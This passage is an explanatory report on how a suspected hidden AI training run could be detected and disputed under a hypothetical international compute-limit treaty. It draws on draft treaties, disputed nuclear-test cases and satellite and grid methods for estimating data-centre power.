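# How a dispute over a suspected hidden AI training run could unfold and be adjudicated

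## What a hidden training run is and what an agreement would forbid

A hidden training run is a large computation that creates or improves an AI model and that a state conceals from the other parties to an agreement limiting such computations. No binding international limit of this kind appears to be in force as of December 2026, so no council or court has had to judge an accusation of breaking one. Researchers have drafted such limits, however, and states that adopted one might come to suspect each other of cheating. Arms control has a long record of such suspicions, including over tremors that might have been nuclear tests and laboratories that might have been weapons plants. An accusation about AI training would raise many of the same problems of evidence and judgement.

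### Training and how to measure it

The AI model behind a modern chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a computer gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this over an enormous amount of data. A training run is the computation that produces a model this way or substantially improves an existing one. The same machines also do inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests without changing its parameters.

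The boundary between training and inference is not always clear. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, a companion to a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. That includes the long first stage, pre-training, and the later rounds, called post-training. One common form of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the scores. Producing those attempts is inference, but it is done for the purpose of training. The draft's wording seems to cover the whole process, though not explicitly, and a government whose data centre looked suspiciously busy would have good reason to dispute that reading.

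The size of a run is a count of floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a single addition or multiplication, and the totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. There are two ways to arrive at a total. The developer can work from the design of the model. For a standard language model the usual approximation is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, so a model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of data comes to about 10^26 FLOP. An outsider normally knows neither figure and has to work from the hardware:

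total FLOP = number of chips × rated operations per second × seconds × share of the rated speed achieved

The treaty draft rates the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, at 990 trillion operations per second. If the chips achieve half of that because they spend some time waiting for data, one H100 would need about 6,400 years to perform 10^26 operations. A cluster of 25,000 would need about 94 days, and a cluster of 100,000 a little over three weeks. A state that uses fewer chips has to run them for longer, and the chips draw electricity and give off heat the whole time.

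The last term of the formula is the hardest for an outsider to determine. Someone who knows the exact chip count and dates, but not whether the chips achieved 30% or 50% of their rated speed, cannot tell a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP from one of 10^26. Number formats cause a similar but smaller problem, since chips can do more operations per second when each operation is less precise. The treaty draft counts either the raw operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so using less precise arithmetic does not lower a developer's count.

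### Where a run could hide

If an agreement requires states to declare their AI chips and any training run above a certain size, a state could cheat in three different places.

A state could use an undeclared site, meaning a data centre full of chips that the other parties do not know about. It would breach the agreement before any training started, because it had failed to declare the chips. The accuser's main difficulty is finding the building. If inspectors get inside and count the chips, they have established a violation, whatever the chips were being used for.

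A host could also carry out an undeclared run at a declared site. The dispute would then be about how the chips were used, since everyone knows where they are. The host can say the chips were serving customers, which is permitted and uses the same halls and a similar amount of electricity. Counting the chips would not settle the dispute, so the accuser needs records of the work itself or some reliable sign that distinguishes training from inference.

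The state could also declare a run and let it exceed its limit. For example, a cluster of 25,000 H100s could finish a declared run of 10^26 FLOP in 94 days and then continue for another 94, doubling the size of the run. Satellite images would show the same lit and cooled building throughout. Only somebody with access to the logs, or to equipment that meters the chips, could catch the overrun while it was happening.

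Splitting a run makes all of this harder. In an August 2026 article for War on the Rocks, Mark Daley treats a clandestine cluster as a problem of detection, and a run distributed across several firms or countries as one of accounting and attribution. Each piece may sit below the threshold at a known site, so only the total violates the agreement, and someone has to show that the pieces belong to the same run. He adds that better algorithms can let a fully compliant run produce a more capable model than the negotiators expected.

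### What exists in December 2026

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far agreed to talk. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two governments would exchange views on AI risks and benefits, set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, and hold the next round in November. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

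As far as officials have described it, the agenda covers testing and warnings. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of evaluating advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents. It is unclear whether the November round took place. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave the 27th as the confirmed date. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article of 24 November, still described the meeting as scheduled for that month and proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

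The two presidents also reached an understanding when they met in Shenzhen in November. According to Bessent, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, they agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks included this, so a dispute over the understanding would have no text to start from. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

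None of these arrangements caps the size of a training run or requires either government to disclose one. A cap does not seem close either, since VOA quotes President Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Only proposals describe what a limit might contain.

### Two proposed designs

Daley's War on the Rocks article describes an agreement under which the United States and China would warn each other of large training runs. A run that used more than a set amount of computation on covered chips would be illegal unless it was declared in advance and monitored. A state that met these conditions could train a model of any size. Daley leaves the threshold for declaration open.

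National law would oblige laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal any tampering. The two states would jointly govern a technical secretariat, which would receive narrow reports of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If it found a discrepancy, it could ask for managed access, a visit under rules that let inspectors investigate one question while the host protects unrelated secrets. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

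Daley acknowledges that an agreement depends on both governments valuing protection from surprise more than the chance to surprise each other. A state that believes a large enough lead in AI would be decisive and permanent has no reason to give its rival notice, so the leading state may stay out while the one behind wants to join. He also worries that compliance records reveal too much, because a series of harmless-looking reports could expose how often a laboratory runs experiments or how fast a country can mobilise its computing power. He proposes separating the compliance signal from all other information by technical means as well as by promise, but says that whether this can work against a determined state is conjecture.

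Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a much stricter agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until somebody knows how to build it safely. Their draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. By their estimates, some models that companies have already released exceed the 10^24 limit, including DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). The version on the If Anyone Builds It site adds a lower limit of 10^23 for post-training, and counts any further training of a model older than the treaty as post-training, so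 that a state can't keep improving a powerful existing model under the higher limit.

The MIRI draft relies heavily on controlling chips. Scher and colleagues argue that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, frontier development needs thousands of them, and their supply chain is concentrated. Their coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones from manufacture and monitor what they do, at first through inspectors with continuing physical access. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s take about 15 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and four years to reach 10^24. So an unmonitored cluster of the permitted size can do the small runs that need no approval, but a prohibited run on it would be so slow as to be nearly useless. The weak point is that several such clusters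 could work together. The web version forbids this, but someone would still have to notice it.

The draft also restricts research into better training algorithms, since these let a developer get more capability from the same number of operations. Such research seems much harder to police than a warehouse of chips. The draft concedes that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

A clause in the web version requires a party that discovers an over-limit run on its own territory to report and halt it. This matters a good deal for disputes because governments are responsible under the treaty for what companies in their jurisdiction do, and a government may learn of a company's violation late, perhaps from its accuser. The clause gives such a government an option other than denying everything.

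### The reference agreement

The two designs would give different verdicts on the same facts. A secret run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP is a grave violation under the MIRI draft, and under Daley's scheme it depends on a number that nobody has chosen. To follow a dispute from beginning to end one needs a fixed set of rules, and the imaginary treaty that serves here, the reference agreement, has two:

- No party may carry out, or allow on its territory, a training run above 10^26 FLOP unless it has declared the run and accepted monitoring.
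- Every party must declare all its covered chips. A covered chip is an AI chip that the agreement requires its parties to declare.

The first rule follows Daley in punishing concealment rather than size. The second is closer to MIRI's approach and makes a hidden stock of chips a violation by itself. The threshold is a hundred times higher than the one in MIRI's prohibition. A run at that level occupies tens of thousands of H100s for weeks or months, which should leave traces that another state could detect or misread.

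State A accuses State B of a hidden training run. Neither stands for a real country, and State B may well be innocent. The agreement is an illustration, not a forecast that states will sign anything like it. A real text would need pages of definitions and exceptions that these two rules leave out.

A dispute under it can go through six stages:

1. **Indicator:** State A observes something that makes a violation more likely without proving it.
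2. **Assessment:** its analysts weigh the observation against innocent explanations.
3. **Clarification:** State A formally asks State B to explain.
4. **Inspection:** inspectors examine the suspected site.
5. **Finding:** an authorised body reaches a formal conclusion on whether State B complied.
6. **Response:** the other parties decide what to do about it.

Governments can depart from this sequence at almost any point. A satisfactory answer to the request for clarification may end the matter. State A may also go straight from its own assessment to a response if it distrusts the inspectors or wants to protect the source of its information.

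## What makes an event ambiguous: lessons from disputed nuclear tests

State A will rarely see a training run directly. It will see something that a training run could have caused, but usually so could something else. An ambiguous event is an observation that either a permitted or a forbidden activity could have produced. How ambiguous it is depends on which instruments recorded it and how the parties worded the rule. For example, a tremor can look suspicious for a week and then turn out to be ordinary once somebody finds a better recording.

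An accusation can be uncertain in three ways. The accuser may not know what happened, for example whether a tremor came from a bomb or an earthquake. It may know what happened but not who did it. Or it may know both and still face a dispute over whether the treaty forbids the act. More data can help with the first two questions, but the third depends on how the treaty is interpreted. These doubts compound. If State A is 80% sure that a run took place, 90% sure that State B was responsible for it and 70% sure that the rule covers it, it is only about 50% sure of a violation.

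Disputed nuclear tests are useful for studying ambiguous events because governments have watched for tests for decades and outside scientists can check much of the data. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions. It has 187 signatories but is not yet in force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. Its monitoring network already operates, and the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO (2026), counts 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. The network monitors ground vibrations, sound in the sea and air, and radioactive traces.

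### The Kara Sea tremor of 1997

Early on 16 August 1997, seismometers in northern Europe picked up a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons until 1990. A prototype of the test-ban treaty's data centre, then in Virginia, automatically calculated a location within hours. Ringdal, Kværna and colleagues report in *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (1997) that the centre's first analysis did not rule out a location on land and found signals similar to those of an explosion.

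Other evidence also suggested a nuclear test. The Columbia University geologist Sykes (1997) collected the press reports in *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating*. Satellites had seen trucks moving at the test site, and technicians there had been plugging holes and stringing cables for measuring equipment. On 28 August the Washington Times cited Pentagon officials who expressed "high confidence" that there had been a nuclear test, equivalent to 100 to 1,000 tonnes of TNT.

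The tremor's location contradicted this. Earthquakes and explosions both produce compressional waves (P waves) and slower shear waves (S waves), which fall further behind the longer they travel. Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, report that the gap between the two at a Finnish station called KEV was about eight seconds longer than it had been for a Soviet nuclear explosion in 1990. The tremor had therefore started roughly 80 km further from the station than the explosion had.

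Frode Ringdal, director of the Norwegian seismological centre NORSAR, combined data from several stations to locate the event. On 21 August, a week before the newspaper story, he faxed the Pentagon that it was offshore and at least 100 km from the test site. A classified US Air Force study of 4 September estimated the distance at about 130 km. The sea there is about 400 metres deep. Richards and Kim thought a nuclear test there was not credible without further evidence, such as underwater sound or signs of a vast drilling operation.

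The relative strength of the P and S waves also helped. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and makes strong P waves, whereas an earthquake is a slip along a fault and makes relatively strong S waves. The rock they pass through alters both, so it is safest to compare one station's recordings of several events in the same area. The best station for this, an array in northern Norway, was under repair after a power surge. KEV did not belong to the treaty network, but it had recorded earlier nuclear explosions, and the August tremor had weak P waves compared with those. A Los Alamos analysis, *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* (1997), also grouped it with the region's earthquakes, well apart from the nuclear explosions there. Ringdal's team found a second, smaller tremor from the same spot about four hours later, which looks like an aftershock.

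Some of the early confusion came from numbers reported without their caveats. Analysts had entered a depth of zero because they had no station close enough to measure it, but the Washington Times treated the zero as evidence against an undersea earthquake. The data centre's magnitude of 3.9 was an average from two stations, with no correction for stations that consistently record strong signals. Sykes corrected it to 3.25. Even if the event had been a nuclear explosion, that magnitude would imply a yield of about 50 tonnes, half the low end of the newspaper's range.

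The Director of Central Intelligence, George Tenet, asked four outside experts to review the case. The CIA's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997) gave their conclusions on 4 November, 80 days after the tremor. The experts agreed with the agency that Russia had conducted weapons-related experiments at Novaya Zemlya in mid-August. They concluded that the tremor was almost certainly unconnected with those experiments and was not nuclear, but that the seismic data could not show with certainty whether it was an explosion or an earthquake.

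Richards and Kim had already written in *Nature* that the event could only have been an earthquake. Sykes described a strong consensus for this among specialists in four countries, including Norway. He slightly overstated the agreement, since Ringdal and colleagues thought an earthquake likely but called the comparison of P and S waves inconclusive. Even so, the seismologists seem to have had the better argument. Sykes estimated that an explosion in the water would have needed about 10 tonnes of TNT, far more than oil prospectors use, and it is hard to see who would have set one off there.

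The panel's remaining doubt made no difference under the treaty, which allows chemical explosions of any size. Ringdal (1998) lists a tremor of August 1987 in the Novaya Zemlya record as a confirmed chemical blast of one kilotonne. The earthquake of August 1997 was unrelated to the weapons work Russia was doing that month, but the coincidence made it look like a treaty violation. The work itself may have been entirely legal, and a ministry spokesman told Bellona (1997), an environmental organisation, that it complied with the treaty and that the tremor was natural.

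### The Lop Nur signals of 2020

A similar accusation against China is still unresolved. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and tried to hide it. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a CTBT signatory. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for new American tests.

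His colleague Christopher Yeaw supplied details on 17 February. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event, which he said came from China's Lop Nur test site, about 720 km away. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, Brumfiel (2026) reports in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. He also ruled out mining blasts and an earthquake, according to Ammon News' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*.

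Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, issued a statement on the day of each speech. On 6 February he said the network had detected nothing "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion". On 17 February he said it had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, whose cause nobody could assess with confidence from its data alone. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) finds it unclear why the account changed.

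The two statements are compatible, though. The earlier one responded to reports of tests in the hundreds of tonnes, and the network can identify an explosion as consistent with a nuclear test only if it is about 500 tonnes or larger. It can detect far smaller events but cannot identify them. Still, most people who read only the earlier statement would have assumed the instruments had recorded nothing.

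Distance and wave strength largely settled the Kara Sea case, but they could not settle the 2020 event because the signal was faint and NORSAR had data from only one station. Its seismologists found strong P waves relative to the S waves, as an explosion would produce, but cautioned that an earthquake can look the same from a single station. They concluded that they could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Seismologists also have little to compare the signal with. RCTWG (2026), a Californian tsunami working group, notes that the documented Lop Nur tests of 1990 to 1996 had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5. The smallest of those shook the ground about 140 times as strongly as the 2020 event.

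The location is also uncertain. Osugi puts the CTBTO's coordinates well over 100 km from the test site, while Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, places the epicentre beneath it. Rombach also argues that the pair of signals matches neither natural earthquakes nor typical mining blasts, and could be an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity around it. But earthquakes can also produce paired jolts, according to *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing*, a *Science* article that Thomas (2026) reposted. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two signals are about 60 km apart, whereas a cavity would collapse where the bomb went off. With signals this weak, the gap may be entirely error, but in that case the coordinates don't help establish whether the event occurred at the test site.

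Two groups looked for other evidence. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington compared commercial images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They consider the images inconclusive because China could have used another part of the site or left nothing visible from above.

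Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reprocessed the network's own data with a more sensitive method. The method searches for stretches that resemble recordings of known events, rather than for a jump in the vibrations, and can lower the detection threshold about tenfold. Kitov did not know the alleged time of the test, so he processed three days of data. He found 30 possible events in an area several hundred kilometres across, most of them at hours that suggested mining and other industry. Analysts have not reviewed these events, and none is evidence of a bomb. But they show how much of the region's activity is too small to appear in the official bulletins, so an innocent tremor could easily turn up on any given day.

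Rodgers and Bermudez add that if the US claim is true, China must have gone to great lengths to hide the signs. That may be so, but it makes the accusation compatible with almost any search that finds nothing. Finding nothing is weak evidence of innocence and can't be evidence of guilt. Radioactive gas would be much better evidence. Osugi notes that nobody has announced finding any, and the most useful gases decay too fast to collect new samples years later.

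### How decoupling hides an explosion

DiNanno alleged that China had used decoupling, which means setting off a device inside a large underground cavity. The hot gas has room to expand before it presses on the walls, so less of the energy turns into seismic waves. An analyst who knows the amount of muffling can correct for it:

true yield = apparent yield × decoupling factor

Liang reports the factors in a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences. The largest on record is 70, for a test in a salt dome, and for other rock the study gives 20 to 40. Kitov cites a factor of only 5 to 10 for chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities. Osugi reports that NORSAR put the apparent size of the 2020 event at 3 to 15 tonnes, and Rombach gives a US estimate of 10. The true yields would then be as follows, in tonnes of TNT:

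| Apparent yield | Tunnel-shaped cavity (5–10) | Cavity in rock (20–40) | Cavity in salt (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15–30 | 60–120 | 210 |
| 10 | 50–100 | 200–400 | 700 |
| 15 | 75–150 | 300–600 | 1,050 |

Even if everyone agrees that a faint signal came from a decoupled explosion, the yield could have been anything from 15 tonnes to more than a kilotonne. The difference matters militarily because, according to the National Academies study, tests below 100 tonnes are useful mainly for safety work and simple low-yield devices, while those between 100 and 1,000 tonnes could help develop better weapon designs.

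Which column applies depends on geology, and the sources describe Lop Nur's geology differently. Rodgers and Bermudez consider the site well suited to decoupling because it lies in a salt lake. Liang notes that China's past tests there took place in granite and other rock. Salt would also make radioactive evidence scarcer. Kitov explains that gas can seep to the surface through cracks in hard rock, but thick salt can seal it in.

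Kitov estimates that hiding a one-kilotonne explosion takes a cavity about 20 metres in radius, or some 33,000 cubic metres. If the volume scales with yield, an explosion of 200 to 400 tonnes would need roughly 7,000 to 13,000 cubic metres, and the tester would have to excavate and dispose of that much rock.

Decoupling also makes it easy to argue in a circle. Rombach multiplies the 10 tonnes by 20 to 40 and gets 200 to 400 tonnes. He then takes the fact that permitted chemical experiments are less powerful than that as a strong sign that the explosion was nuclear. But the larger figure follows only if China decoupled an explosion, which is part of what he needs to prove. Without that assumption, the signal implies only 10 tonnes, and an ordinary chemical blast or a small earthquake could have produced it. The second signal gives the assumption some support if it came from a collapsing cavity.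 Rombach himself calls the evidence inconclusive.

Experiments can show what signals a muffled explosion produces. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the experiment as an imitation of the kind of test the US accuses China of conducting. Such experiments could reveal features other than size that distinguish muffled explosions, but they can't add to the seismic data recorded around Lop Nur in 2020.

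### The flash of 1979

If the Lop Nur event was a test, China almost certainly conducted it, because it took place deep inside the country. An explosion over the open ocean is harder to attribute. On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite, built to watch for nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, recorded a double flash of light far south of Africa. Nuclear explosions in air typically produce such a flash, because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball. A White House panel of scientists concluded that the signal was probably not nuclear and suggested that a small meteoroid might have hit the satellite. Other American analysts thought it was a test. Suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa, alone or together, but neither has ever acknowledged a test.

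The doubt about what happened never went away, but even someone certain that the flash was a nuclear explosion still had to work out whose it was. Under the law of the time, the answer determined whether there was a violation at all. Israel and South Africa had joined the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere. France and China had not, as Sykes mentions in his history of the bans, so a test by either of them would not have been a breach. The case against Israel and South Africa rested largely on working out who could have built a bomb and wanted to test it in secret. That kind of argument fails if there is a candidate nobody has thought of.

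### The zero-yield dispute

In 2019 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was "probably" conducting low-yield nuclear tests, and the State Department has since repeatedly reported that Russia does not keep to its testing moratorium. Russia rejects the charge. The dispute over what happens in the tunnels at Novaya Zemlya is hard to settle partly because the CTBT bans nuclear explosions without defining the term.

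Under the American reading, known as the zero-yield standard, whether an experiment is permitted depends on its chain reaction. When an atom of plutonium splits, it releases neutrons that can split others. If each split causes fewer than one more on average, the reaction dies out and the experiment is subcritical, which is permitted. If each causes more than one, the reaction grows and the experiment is supercritical, which is forbidden even if it releases hardly any energy. Liang writes that all the negotiating parties understood the ban in this way. Rodgers and Bermudez say that there is no agreed definition and that the negotiators chose to leave the matter open. Both accounts may be right, since negotiators can share an understanding that they never put in the text, but an unwritten understanding is easier for a government to dispute later.

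Even a definition would not have been enough, because no seismic network can detect whether a test crosses the American line. New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* describes Soviet steel vessels, called Kolba, that could contain weapons experiments of up to 50 kilograms of TNT equivalent, a ten-thousandth of the 500 tonnes at which the treaty's network can identify a test. An outside observer could not tell a legal experiment in such a vessel from an illegal one.

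Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that, if the US insists on testing, one option is for the nuclear powers to permit very small tests, perhaps below 500 tonnes, and monitor them openly. This would raise the legal limit to about the level that instruments can detect. It would also legalise some tests that are useful for designing better weapons.

The test ban has no exception for good motives. The Carnegie Endowment's Panda told NPR, in a report on Michigan Public (2026), that there are benign explanations for small Chinese tests. For example, China might want to make sure that its warheads cannot go off by accident. That motive would make a test less alarming, but the test would still break the ban. Accidents are harder to classify. Rodgers and Bermudez describe an American safety test in 1957 that unexpectedly produced a yield of 500 tonnes. If a state's legal experiment accidentally causes a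 nuclear explosion, its adversaries will see a test, and the state will have trouble proving that it meant to stay within the rules.

### The same doubts about a training run

Suppose State A learns that a large declared data centre in State B has run at full power for three months. State A has detected enough computing activity for a training run above 10^26 FLOP, but has not identified one. To identify one, it needs a signal that distinguishes training from inference, as P and S waves distinguished explosions from earthquakes, and recordings of known training runs on similar equipment. State B's declared runs could provide those recordings, as earlier nuclear explosions did for the Kara Sea event. A state that had never declared a run would be harder to judge.

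Splitting a run between sites is the closest counterpart to decoupling. If State B divides 10^26 FLOP equally among 20 sites, each performs only 5 × 10^24, and State A has to multiply what it sees at one site by 20 to get the total. To prove a violation, State A can't assume that all 20 sites took part in the same run. It would need evidence linking them, such as heavy data traffic between the sites at the right times.

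Estimates for a single site can also rest on assumptions. An analyst who doesn't know how hard the chips worked may assume they ran at 50% of their rated speed, as the seismologists assumed a depth of zero, and a minister may later quote the result as a measurement.

Doubt about who is responsible should be rarer, because the reference agreement makes each party answerable for its own territory. If the data centre is in State B, State B has broken the rule even if a foreign company rented the chips. Who ordered the run still affects how the other parties respond and whether a second state has also broken the rule.

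The hard case is a model whose training location is unknown. Suppose an anonymous group publishes a model that nobody declared and that is plainly too capable to have been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. State A might suspect State B because few other states have enough chips, but this is the same process of elimination as in 1979. If the run took place in a country outside the agreement and no party to the agreement was behind it, there was no violation.

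The reference agreement is weakest on the rule itself, because it limits "a training run" without saying where one run ends and the next begins. Suppose State B spends 7 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training a model. Six months later it spends another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, of which 3 × 10^25 goes on generating the model's attempts at its tasks and the rest on adjusting its parameters. It declares neither. Both governments could agree on all these figures and still disagree about the verdict:

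- If each stage is a separate run, the two come to 7 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25, and both are legal.
- If they are one run but the attempts count as inference, the total is 8 × 10^25, which is also legal.
- If they are one run and everything counts, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and State B has broken the agreement.

If the parties count each stage separately, a developer could evade the limit by stopping at 9 × 10^25 and starting again the next morning. Counting all the computation that has ever shaped a model's parameters would prevent this, but then any update to a very large model, even one that takes an afternoon, would be part of a run above the limit. The parties could exempt small additions, such as those under 1% of the limit, but they would then need a rule about how many a developer may make.

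Even the cumulative count misses some of the computation behind a model. A developer can train a new model on the outputs of an old one, which is called distillation. The new model starts from fresh parameters, so its count starts at zero although it inherits much of what the old one could do. The count also omits the many trial runs developers make to find good settings before the main run, because the parameters from those runs don't carry over into the final model. The two sentences of the reference agreement don't settle which computation counts, so State B's lawyers could defend the first count and State A's lawyers the third without misreading the text.

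## Unexplained electricity use as evidence

Before State A and State B can argue about how to count operations, State A has to notice that something is running, and electricity use is a likely first clue. A training run of 10^26 FLOP can draw as much power as 100,000 American homes for a month, and nearly all of that power becomes heat that the operator must remove. Electricity use is unexplained if State A can't match it to a declared data centre or a known factory, or if a declared data centre draws far more than its declared work should need.

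### How a large site becomes visible

Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains a public database of large AI data centres. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish such a site from a warehouse or factory in satellite images. Cooling units with fans on top stand around the building or on its roof, and rows of backup generators, usually diesel, stand beside it. A substation connects the site to the grid, and in China it is often inside a building of its own.

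The cooling equipment gives an estimate of size. Analysts identify the type of unit, measure its fans and apply a formula:

power of computing equipment = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At one Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI's estimate was very close in both cases where it could check the true cooling capacity. But two cases are few, and manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true capacity could be half or double the estimate. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The method may be slightly less accurate than that, because Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit some of the cases it used to check it.

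Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

A series of satellite images can also show when a site starts operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a campus in Inner Mongolia from land clearing in October 2023. In June 2025, coloured smears appeared on the fans of the first finished building. Spinning blades cause these smears because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. In March 2026, there was water vapour above that building but none above its neighbour, where a crane was still at work. By August 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the campus had 170 MW of computing equipment.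 Spinning fans are decent evidence that the machines are on, but they don't show what the machines are computing.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds ordinary satellite photographs better for following construction than for discovering new sites. Even at a known site, power estimates can vary widely. For xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Epoch AI's method gave 200 to 500 MW, against a published expectation of 300 MW. The same study describes an aerial survey that caught a permit violation at Colossus. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, the survey found 35, and the company began removing the extra ones after public complaints. The survey could catch this because the turbines stand outdoors, whereas the chips and computations that the reference agreement limits are inside the building.

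Heat may help locate sites. SatVu, a British company, launched a thermal satellite in March 2026 that can resolve details 3.5 metres across, by day or night. But buildings not used for computing can also have warm roofs, and SatVu told DataCentreNews UK that it also plans to monitor steel and cement works.

Epoch AI's searches usually start from company announcements, news reports and earlier databases. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Some of the rest may be missing only because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. State A would have to find a secret data centre without the leads Epoch AI relies on, because nobody would announce it.

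Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that a state could obtain another country's grid records through espionage, or use devices that measure activity on the grid. Maps of the grid may also give some indication of a data centre's size. *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data* (2026) divides the country into hexagonal cells and sorts those with known data centres by power demand. For unclear cases, a classifier used only features of the surrounding grid, including nearby transmission lines, substations and power plants. In total, 40 cells had very large data centres, 151 had smaller ones and three remained uncertain. This does not show that the method could find a secret site, because every cell already had a known data centre in it, so the classifier never had to distinguish data centres from other large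 electricity users, such as aluminium smelters.

All these methods get worse as sites get smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the practical limit for satellites at about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. It cites an image classifier that found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A 1 MW site uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 0.1 MW site fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to hide one, they think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out.

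### From megawatts to operations

Suppose State A finds a site whose computing equipment draws 130 MW. According to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, that is roughly what 100,000 H100s need, or 1.3 kW per chip. (Cooling and other overheads would add another 20% to 40% on Epoch AI's usual assumptions, so the grid connection would carry about 156 to 182 MW.) If each chip can do 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40% of that, the calculation is:

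100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The run would use about 90 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At 10 megawatts, the bottom of the range that satellites can reliably cover, it would take a little over a year.

The type of chip changes the answer considerably. Epoch AI measures sites in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a site's peak speed. At Horinger, which it believes uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips, 170 MW supports about 81,000 H100-equivalents. At the Google site, 237 MW supports about 199,000, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, which also projects 904,000 from 395 MW in 2028. Scaling each of these to 130 MW and repeating the sum gives:

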